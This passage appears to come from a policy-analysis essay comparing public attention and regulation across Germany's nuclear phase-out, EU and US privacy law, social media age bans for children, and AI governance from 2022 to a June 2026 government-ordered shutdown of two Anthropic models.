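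So the decision helped the party electorally, but Meyer and Schoen cannot tell whether its leaders made it for that reason. Rinscheid and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Junctures Become Critical?*, attribute the shift to a change in leading politicians' beliefs. Schneider (2025), in *Germany’s Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games*, doubts this explanation in the case of Markus Söder, then Bavaria's environment minister and an early advocate of the shutdown, who later changed position on other issues before important elections. Schneider also points to Merkel's memoirs, which mention the approaching state elections and a 45-kilometre human chain of protesters in Baden-Württemberg.

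The dates suggest mixed motives. The election on 27 March may well have hastened the shutdown of the oldest reactors, but it cannot explain the June law, which came after the CDU had lost. The government could have made both decisions to take away the Greens' best issue before the next national election, or because it had sincerely changed its mind. Schneider surveyed 48 organisations in German energy and climate policy and placed 36, with over three-quarters of the total influence, in the camp that favoured the transition. But the survey began in August 2011, when some of them may just have been joining the winning side.

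Feedback would still matter even if the motive was electoral. The Greens could threaten the CDU only because decades of protest, and then seats in parliament, had kept nuclear power on the political agenda. The decision also reassured the public, as expected from the reassurance loop. Germans' environmental worries rose after the accident and eased once the government acted, particularly among women, Green supporters and people who lived near the oldest reactors.

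### Support returns after 2022

Nuclear power's policy image improved quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine. Gas-fired plants often set the price of all electricity on European markets, so electricity bills rose when Russian gas became scarce. Reactors seemed to offer protection from a hostile supplier. Governments with climate targets had also become more interested in nuclear power because it emits almost no carbon dioxide.

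The newest pressure for nuclear power comes from data centres, which need electricity day and night. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The commission thus faced the complaint that it was holding reactors back, which Congress had once made about its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission.

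In May 2025, Belgium's parliament voted 102 to 8 to repeal the country's 2003 nuclear phase-out law. The two newest reactors already had permission to run until 2035, but two older ones still closed that autumn because their owner had long planned for their closure. Also in 2025, the Swiss government proposed lifting the country's ban on new nuclear plants, and Italy's cabinet approved a bill to bring nuclear power back.

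Spain may be the next country to reverse its nuclear phase-out. In an election on 29 November 2026, conservative parties that support nuclear power defeated the Socialists, whose government had planned since 2019 to close the country's plants. Heatmap's *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) stresses that energy did not decide the election.

Most of these governments were probably responding independently to the same gas prices, but there is some evidence that countries also watched one another. In 2024 a Spanish clean-energy lobbyist told Heatmap that Spain should close its reactors because Germany had: "They're the leading economy in Europe. We are following them." That argument became harder to make as German industry struggled with high energy prices.

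Japan has returned to nuclear power more slowly. Its energy plan of February 2025 dropped the goal of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. In January 2026 the company that owns Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor at another of its plants, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. That brought the number of restarted reactors to 15, out of the 54 Japan had before the accident. The stricter regulator and the custom of asking the local governor for consent remain, so the lasting change in Japan was in who controls nuclear power rather than whether to use it.

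### Is Germany's exit reversible?

German politicians have been reconsidering too. Merz, chancellor since 2025, has called the exit a "strategic mistake", according to Statement's opinion piece *Holding Out Till the Lights Go Out*. The piece also asserts that most Germans would like to restart the reactors that are still intact. The far-right AfD proposed a restart in parliament in March 2026, as CNA's *歐洲能源變局* (2026) reported from Taiwan. In November, Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported that the think tank R21 had called for a larger role for nuclear power. The same month, taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) reported that the government wanted a stake in Urenco, a nuclear fuel company whose German shareholders no longer need it.

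The Greens find it hardest to adapt, because opposition to nuclear power is the reason the party exists. Their share of the vote fell from 15 per cent in 2021 to 11.6 per cent in 2025, which the Bertelsmann Foundation links partly to their growing distance from public opinion on nuclear power.

None of this has brought a reactor back into operation. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers wrote to the government that a restart was "technically feasible and sensible" (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on the news site news.de, replied that it might take four years and would cost more than it was worth. The former managers have a stake in the question, but even the restart they described would require repairs. Crews have been dismantling the plants since they closed, and in October 2025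 they blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria.

Nuclear phase-outs show hysteresis because reversing one requires plants that can still run. Belgium could keep two reactors because they were still running, and Japan could restart some because their owners had maintained them while they stood idle. A simple majority in the Bundestag could repeal Germany's phase-out law, but repeal would not rebuild the plants or bring back their trained staff. Each year of dismantling makes a restart more expensive, so the exit becomes harder to undo even as support for undoing it grows. Merz has called the exit a mistake that Germans will have to live with.

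## Social media, 2013 to 2026: years of complaint, then bans for children

Social media had billions of users before most governments had written any rules for it, which made it harder to restrict than nuclear power, where a government can order a few dozen reactors to close. People in Europe and the United States complained for years about what the platforms did with personal data. The European Union (EU) passed a strict privacy law in 2016, while the US Congress held hearings but passed nothing comparable. From late 2024, governments on several continents began to bar children from the platforms.

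### How Snowden rescued a European privacy law

In January 2012 the European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to replace a 1995 law. Companies would need people's explicit consent to collect their data, and regulators could fine them up to 2 per cent of their worldwide income.

*How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) traces what happened next in the European Parliament. Technology companies hired former politicians and officials to lobby their old colleagues. By May 2013 the lead committee had received more than 3,000 amendments and had postponed its vote. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the bill, said that companies had written over 80 per cent of the amendments suggested from outside. He feared that Parliament would end up weakening the existing law. On 6 June the justice commissioner,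 Viviane Reding, promised only that protection would not fall below its 1995 level.

Within a day, newspapers were reporting on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, which described how the agency collected data from Google, Facebook and other American companies. Rossi counted articles in leading newspapers of the EU's five largest countries and found that coverage of internet privacy tripled. In October 2013 the committee approved a strengthened draft with one vote against. The full Parliament approved it in March 2014, with 621 members in favour. Chancellor Angela Merkel, whose government had opposed the draft, began criticising Britain for delaying it.

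The scandal was about government spying, while the GDPR mainly regulates companies and does not cover national security. The head of DigitalEurope, an industry association, complained that Reding was confusing the two. But American officials had lobbied against the draft alongside the companies, which now looked like partners in surveillance. *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation* used leaked position papers to compare what business groups wanted with five main parts of the law. American firms had the least influence where public attention was high, because their money and connections had become liabilities.

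The long run of coverage does not prove an attention loop, because Snowden and the journalists kept releasing new documents for many months.

A detailed draft of the law already existed when Snowden's leaks came, just as Germany already had a detailed policy when the Fukushima accident happened. *Regulating the European Data-Driven Economy* (Laurer and Seidl, 2020) argues that earlier data protection institutions had strengthened privacy advocates inside the Commission, who produced a strict draft, and that the leaks then kept it from being weakened. *Explaining the Emergence of European Data Protection Norms* likewise treats EU institutions as the main force and the leaks as an outside shock.

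In the negotiations that followed, companies won back some of what they had lost. The final law of 2016 allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is double the original proposal but less than the 5 per cent Parliament had voted for. The law usually requires consent to be "unambiguous", and requires explicit consent only in certain cases, such as for sensitive data.

### The American stalemate

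In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Most of these users had never taken the quiz but were friends of people who had. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, answered questions in Congress for two days that April. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71 per cent in 2015 to 50 per cent in 2019. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, about a month's revenue. By late 2026 Congress had not passed a general privacy law.

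People kept using Facebook despite distrusting it. The company had about 240 million monthly users in the United States and Canada at both the start and the end of 2018. A 2023 experiment by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues helps explain why people keep using a product they resent. On average, American students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed on it, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, including themselves. Facebook therefore lost little business to distrust and could still afford to lobby.

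Lobbying was just as intense in Brussels, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The two American parties also disagreed about the remedy. In 2022 a House committee approved a privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but House leaders never brought it to a floor vote. California Democrats objected that it would override their state's stronger law, which many Republicans and companies wanted it to do. The parties also disagreed over when individuals could sue. Another attempt failed in 2024. The recombinant DNA bills of the 1970s had run into the same dispute over whether federal rules should override local ones.

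The stalemate partly sustained itself. California had passed its law in June 2018 to head off a ballot measure, and about twenty states later passed their own. Each new state law gave companies another reason to want a federal override and another group of politicians a reason to oppose one.

Facebook also made promises and limited the data that outside apps could collect, and in 2019 Zuckerberg publicly asked for new regulation. This may have given the company more time, but it did not restore trust, so the reassurance loop was weak at best. The lopsided committee vote suggests that public concern reached Congress and that the bill failed because of disagreement over state laws and lawsuits.

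### The argument over harm to teenagers

Protecting children was an easier cause. An age limit is simple to explain and does not affect most of a platform's business with adults. Parents who would not take away their own child's phone while every classmate had one could support a rule that covered all the children.

Governments began by restricting phones in schools, which they already controlled. France banned phones in primary and lower secondary schools in 2018. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, counted bans in 60 education systems at the end of 2023 and 79 a year later. The evidence that these bans improve mental health is thin. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools and found that wellbeing was no better where phone rules were strict. Pupils at the stricter schools used their phones less at school, but not over the whole day. A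 French bill of July 2026 combined limits on social media with a phone ban in high schools, according to the South China Morning Post's *France parliament approves social media ban for children under 15* (2026).

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case for age limits in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He blames smartphones and social media for the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since about 2012, particularly among girls, and proposes keeping children off social media until 16.

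Critics reply that the measured link is tiny. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge answered that this figure combines social media with television, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at about 0.2, which explains 4 per cent of the variation.

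Even 4 per cent can matter. Suppose that symptoms follow a bell curve and that 16 per cent of girls have symptoms bad enough to need help, which puts the cut-off one standard deviation above the average. If heavy use raised average symptoms by 0.06 standard deviations, about 17 per cent of heavy users would be past the cut-off. If it raised them by 0.2, about 21 per cent would be, nearly a third more than the original 16 per cent.

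This assumes that social media causes the symptoms, but unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 experiments, most of which asked people to cut down, found an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haidt objects that the review mixed very short breaks with long ones, and that experiments on individuals cannot show what would happen if a whole class left together. What the students said about TikTok supports the second objection, but it also means that nobody had tested the policy before governments adopted it. The evidence did not justify the confidence of Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who spoke of a "clear, causal link" between social media and harm to young people's mental health, according to Tech.co's *Countries That Have Introduced Social Media Age Restrictions*.

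### Australia's ban and its first results

Haidt's book influenced Australian politics through Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, who has said that his wife read it and told him to do something. He announced a state law, and the federal government soon promised a national one. Parliament passed the national law in November 2024, about a week after receiving the bill. Both main parties supported it, while the American privacy bills never had bipartisan support for long enough to pass.

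The law took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, but children and parents face no penalty. Platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first months, according to the regulator's figures reported by Social Media Today.

Surveys found a much smaller change in what children did. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a study by the regulator eSafety, questioned 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the ban and again about three months after it began.

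| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child holds an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child says most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent feels pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parent does not know that the child used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

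Use fell less than account ownership because children can watch many videos without an account or borrow someone else's. Those who still had an account most often said it was because the platform had not yet asked their age. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and found much the same. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 in the study still used restricted platforms. Daily use stayed level among children of 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. If use would otherwise have risen at 14 and 15 too, the ban reduced it a little more than the before-and-after figures imply.

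The most promising result may be that children and parents now think fewer other people use social media, though the change is modest so far. If families stay on social media because others do, a fall in perceived use could later reduce actual use.

The government responded in June 2026 with a bill that would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). The regulator's six-month survey was still under way at the time. In October the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to Hutchinson (2026, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*). Harsher penalties may be needed, since platforms had not asked many children their age. But ministers were acting on a gap measured in March and April, so they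 may go further than necessary.

### How many countries have followed

Perrino (2026), in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, counted more than 60 countries formally exploring age restrictions in October 2026. Eleven had passed or implemented them, and only seven had working bans. The table combines that count with the September survey by the news agency AFP in Ayobami (2026), *Countries move to ban social media for children*.

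| Position in autumn 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Passed or in force | Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Malaysia, Turkey, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, Vietnam |
| Announced, proposed or in preparation (examples) | Austria, Denmark, Greece, Slovenia, Sweden; an EU-wide law |
| Full ban ruled out or opposed (examples) | Estonia, Mexico, South Africa |

Perrino's eleven countries do not include France, whose parliament adopted a ban for under-15s in July, the first in the EU (ABC News, *French lawmakers adopt a sweeping social media ban for children under 15*, 2026). The eleven countries' rules differ widely. Brazil links the accounts of under-16s to their parents' accounts instead of banning them, and China has been adding restrictions since 2019. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to do the identity checks.

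Comparing counts from different trackers can easily exaggerate how fast the idea spread, because they define a restriction differently. WFA's *Social media bans for minors* (2026), a tracker for advertisers, covered 17 markets in March, and the International Center for Law & Economics' *Social Media Bans and the Problem of One-Size-Fits-All Policy* cited 42 countries in the spring. AFP's tally stood at "more than 20" countries in both July and September.

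In the United States, the House passed a children's online safety bill in June 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The Regulatory Review's *Access Bans and Safety by Design* notes that the bill omits an earlier bill's requirement that companies mitigate harm. States again acted before Congress did. In September, California banned platforms from offering addictive features to under-16s, starting in 2027.

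Governments passed the laws despite companies' promises. Meta introduced accounts for teenagers with built-in limits, and later promised to show teenagers only content suitable for a PG-13 film. The film industry's association then sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter calling the comparison "highly misleading", according to Brookings' *How will bans on social media affect children*.

### Copying or a common worry?

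Parents in many countries were watching their children use the same few apps, so many governments might have acted without Australia's influence. Some had begun before Australia did. France passed a law in 2023 that required parental consent for under-15s, though it never took effect. Florida's governor signed a ban on accounts for under-14s in March 2024, the day before Haidt's book came out and eight months before Australia's vote.

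There is also direct evidence of the Australian law's influence. According to GMX, Britain's technology minister said the country would go further than Australia by requiring "highly effective age assurance" instead of "reasonable steps". British officials had evidently studied the Australian wording and its weakness. In August 2026 Google announced age checks for its app store, which eSafety credited partly to the Australian law. The regulator has an interest in saying so, but if companies build such systems for one country, the next can require them more easily, much as substitutes for CFCs made later cuts easier.

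The timing suggests that Australia's decision to pass a ban influenced other governments more than the ban's results did. The disappointing surveys came out between June and August 2026. France adopted its ban in July anyway, and in September the Commission proposed an EU-wide ban for under-13s with supervised access until 15. By then Australia had shown that a democracy could pass such a law and that the platforms would not leave the country. That would make it easier for a cautious minister elsewhere to support a similar law.

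The EU also faced internal pressure to act because separate national age limits would divide the single market. Ireland warned that it might legislate if the EU did not decide. The Commission's proposal would replace the national laws, so governments that wanted a ban pushed the bloc towards a common rule, as they had with GM crops.

Shared worry therefore explains why so many governments wanted to act, and Australia's example probably explains why so many chose an age limit within two years. But Estonia, Mexico and South Africa saw the same example and declined to follow it, and Canada proposed rules on safer design instead.

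The bans limit who may have an account, whereas earlier rules controlled data and content. No single, unusually large event triggered them. Whether they will last is unknown, and several governments will have committed to bans before the best evidence is available. Greece plans to start its ban in January 2027, but Australia's two-year survey will not begin until November 2027.

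## Artificial intelligence, 2022 to 2025: a surge of rule-making and its reversal

Governments let social media spread for more than a decade before restricting it, but they reacted to AI chatbots within months. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. During 2023 AI companies signed pledges at the White House, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, and Britain hosted the first international summit on the subject. By the end of 2025 President Donald Trump had revoked Biden's order, and the European Union (EU) was preparing to delay part of its AI law. Public concern about AI, however, was still close to its 2023 level.

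### News coverage and public concern

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) counted articles about AI on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. The monthly average rose from 132 in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 842 in the six months after. The share of articles with language about danger, crime or weapons rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. The number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377, mostly because there were more articles about AI overall. In samples of sentences about danger, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those published before the release and two-thirds of those published after it. The study found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller.

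Politicians' support for regulating AI grew in the same months. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and a similar number a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. Members of Congress introduced 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. State legislators introduced 191, more than five times as many as the year before.

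Pew Research Center has asked American adults every year since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel, as reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| More concerned than excited, ages 18–29 | 31% | 34% | 42% | 39% | 47% |

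Public concern about AI jumped in 2023 and stayed at the new level. Companies reacted about a year later. According to *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), the share of company annual reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 4.8 per cent in 2022 to 9.8 per cent in 2023, 30.4 per cent in 2024 and 41.2 per cent in 2025.

None of these figures measures how much AI mattered to people compared with other issues. A voter can be uneasy about AI and still choose a president based on something else, such as grocery prices.

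### Letters, pledges and laws

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter, but no major developer paused. The letter cited a set of AI principles named after Asilomar and called for developers to show that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", nearly the words of the Cambridge citizens' board in 1976. Unlike the biologists who asked their own colleagues to stop in 1974, most of the letter's signatories were asking companies they did not run.

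In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, describing their own product in terms that nuclear executives had never used for theirs.

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

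On 30 October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that directed federal agencies to write safety standards and required developers of the largest new models to report their test results to the government. Two days later, Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to study and test such models.

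The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before the surge. The proposal included bans on a few uses of AI and strict checks on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit assessment and policing. After ChatGPT's release, legislators added duties for general-purpose models. As with the EU's privacy law ten years earlier, a detailed draft already existed when the issue drew public attention. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024. It entered into force that August, but Cooley, a law firm, notes that its obligations apply in stages, and most of the high-risk rules were not due to apply until August 2026.

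### A veto, a repeal and a delay

California's legislature passed the most ambitious American AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have covered models that cost at least $100 million and took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Their developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and could have been liable if they did not. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill.

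Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He argued that a rule based on a model's size could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also pointed to the guidance the new federal AI safety institute was preparing. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did not act.

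Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In February governments met in Paris for the successor to the Bletchley summit. The French hosts called the meeting an "action" summit instead of a safety summit. Vice-President JD Vance told the governments that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) quotes this line as typical of the administration's position. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration.

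On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) described the aims as cutting red tape, heading off criticism from large technology companies and making Europe more competitive. There was also a technical reason, which was that the detailed standards showing companies how to comply were late. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that the Commission wanted to link the start of the rules to the availability of such tools, with a maximum delay of 16 months.

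Missing standards would have been a good reason for a delay even without lobbying, but they do not explain why the Commission wanted to loosen data rules in the same package or had already weakened environmental laws that year. The AI changes were part of a general simplification campaign that the EU had pursued since late 2024. The proposal also gave the Commission's AI Office more power. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the EU added a ban on AI tools that produce nude images of real people when it adopted the delay in mid-2026.

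### What changed officials' minds

The 2024 election can explain the repeal of Biden's order without a feedback loop. The Republican platform had promised the repeal, and Trump won, though AI was a minor issue in the election. But the election cannot explain the veto that Newsom, a Democrat, had issued before it, and it explains only part of the change in Europe.

Newsom's veto fits the industry-growth loop better. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) says that companies in the San Francisco Bay Area attracted more than half of the world's venture capital for AI and machine-learning start-ups in 2024. Newsom mentioned the size of the industry near the top of his veto message, so he evidently had it in mind, though that does not prove that it decided the matter. Europe had few such companies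 to protect, and its leaders worried about this lack after a 2024 report on the continent's lagging competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister.

In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a political fund with a promised $100 million for candidates friendly to AI. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that the fund raised $50.1 million in 2025. It launched eight weeks after the industry lost a vote in the Senate, too late to have caused the veto, the repeal or the speech in Paris.

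The policy image changed as well. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three accounts of AI: as a threat to human survival, as an engine of growth that regulation would stall, and as a source of present harms such as surveillance and bias. In 2023 proponents of the survival account had unusual access to governments. By 2025 the growth account was dominant in Washington, usually framed as a race with China. That framing is politically useful because it can be used against any rule. An opponent of a safety test can argue that Chinese companies will not have to take it, without having to argue that the test is useless.

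In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made the race more vivid with a capable, low-cost model, and American technology shares fell sharply. But Trump had revoked Biden's order a week earlier. Judging by Pew's figures, the new image also took hold much more among officials than among the public. Critical coverage of American nuclear power had spread before less friendly committees took up the issue, whereas with AI an election put people with a different image in charge of the venue.

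### Did the pledges reassure anyone?

The voluntary commitments of 2023 look like an example of the reassurance loop. Malhotra and colleagues found that modest voluntary programmes reduce support for regulation if nearly the whole industry takes part, and most of the leading American developers had signed the commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence of each. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. On protecting model weights the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have sensibly kept good security practices secret, and others did not develop the kind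 of model the commitment was meant for. Outsiders could not tell, because the White House had not set up any way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues warn that such pledges can create an illusion of action.

The public does not seem to have been under that illusion, since concern fell by only one percentage point between 2023 and 2024. If anyone was reassured, it was probably officials. The clearest sign is Newsom's reference to the federal safety institute, since he could cite federal work in progress as a reason not to act at the state level. Four months later, the new president revoked the order behind much of that work.

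*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a similar pattern in a role-playing game about AI policy. When players took strong action on safety early, attention sometimes moved to other goals in later turns. A game reflects its designers' assumptions, so this is more an illustration than a test.

### Why the states took over

Three features of American law and politics made the states the obvious alternative to Washington.

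Congress had passed no general AI law for state laws to conflict with. With nuclear power, by contrast, federal law had kept the states out of radiation safety. A single party also controlled many state governments and could pass bills without the other's help. And a large state can in practice regulate the whole country. For example, when California requires a company to publish a safety plan, people in every state can read it.

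AI companies saw this too and asked Congress to override the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and Republican leaders presented it as necessary to stay ahead of China. The Senate's version tied it to $500 million in broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

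Opponents of the moratorium included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Republican critics in the Senate worried about deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people), jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup (2025). Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to a five-year version with exceptions for some state laws, then abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

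That margin overstates the hostility to the moratorium, which was going to lose once the compromise had collapsed. Even Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it. But the vote showed how hard it was to take power away from states that were already using it. Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force, and Goodwin (2025), a law firm, counted more than 1,000 bills pending. The sponsors of these laws and bills, and the governors and attorneys general who stood to lose authority, were already in place to lobby against the moratorium. American privacy law had reached a similar deadlock a few years earlier.

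California then passed a successor to SB 1047. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of academics to study the question. When they reported in June 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, amended the new one to follow their recommendations more closely, according to Tech Policy Press. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and gives them and the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state. It protects whistleblowers and allows fines, but drops SB 1047's approach to liability. The headline of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* sums up the sceptical view.

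The New York legislature had passed its own Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with California's wording, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in. The final law covers companies with revenue above $500 million. Copying California's wording weakened the bill but made it easier to enact, since companies that already had to comply in California had less to lose from a similar law in New York.

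Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. The order also called for a draft federal law to override them, with exceptions for areas such as child safety, according to a summary by the law firm Moore & Van Allen. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) expected the order to face legal obstacles. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a state AI law, eight days after the order.

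### A passing alarm or a lasting change?

Downs's issue-attention cycle only partly fits this period. In the cycle, people discover a problem, demand action, learn what sacrifices it might require and move on. Sceptics can describe 2023 as the alarmed second stage, and the veto, the repeal and the Paris summit all fit this account. The Senate vote does not, nor do the polls, which showed that concern stayed high. Downs also expected the bodies created during an alarm to outlive it, and most of those created during this one did.

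| Created or adopted | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Never withdrawn, never monitored |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| British AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | At work as the AI Security Institute |
| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | At work as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| EU AI Act, August 2024 | In force, with a delay to the high-risk rules proposed |
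| SB 53, September 2025 | Signed, in effect from January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Signed, not yet in effect |

The new names of the two institutes reflect the change of policy image, but neither government closed its institute.

The AI Act and SB 53 count as a change in kind, because developers of advanced models had mostly decided for themselves what to test and what to disclose. The voluntary commitments do not, because they left that decision with the companies. The surge also seems large for its trigger, the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI had released a capable text generator in 2020, and image generators spread in mid-2022, without a similar response from lawmakers. ChatGPT had injured nobody when the bills began to multiply. But its release was not a small event, since it let millions of people try the technology within weeks.

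Persistence is harder to judge. Biden's order plainly did not persist. For the laws that survived, it was still too early to tell at the end of 2025, because the test requires public concern to have returned to roughly its earlier level and it had not.

The case for lasting change is strongest in California. SB 1047 failed, but its veto led to the expert report, which shaped SB 53, which in turn supplied the text for New York. California also had a system for reporting AI incidents before the incidents of 2026. Elsewhere, whether a rule survived depended partly on how many people had to agree to undo it. Trump could revoke Biden's order on his own, whereas the Commission needed the consent of Parliament and national governments even to postpone part of the AI Act.

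## Artificial intelligence in 2026: incidents, elections and calls to slow down

In 2025 the Trump administration removed rules on AI and tried to stop the states from writing their own. In June 2026 it forced two AI models off the market for more than two weeks. That autumn the heads of the leading laboratories called for slower development, and in November Anthropic postponed a training run. By early December Congress had still not passed a law on the most advanced models.

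### The June recall

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received a US export control order to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). This was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

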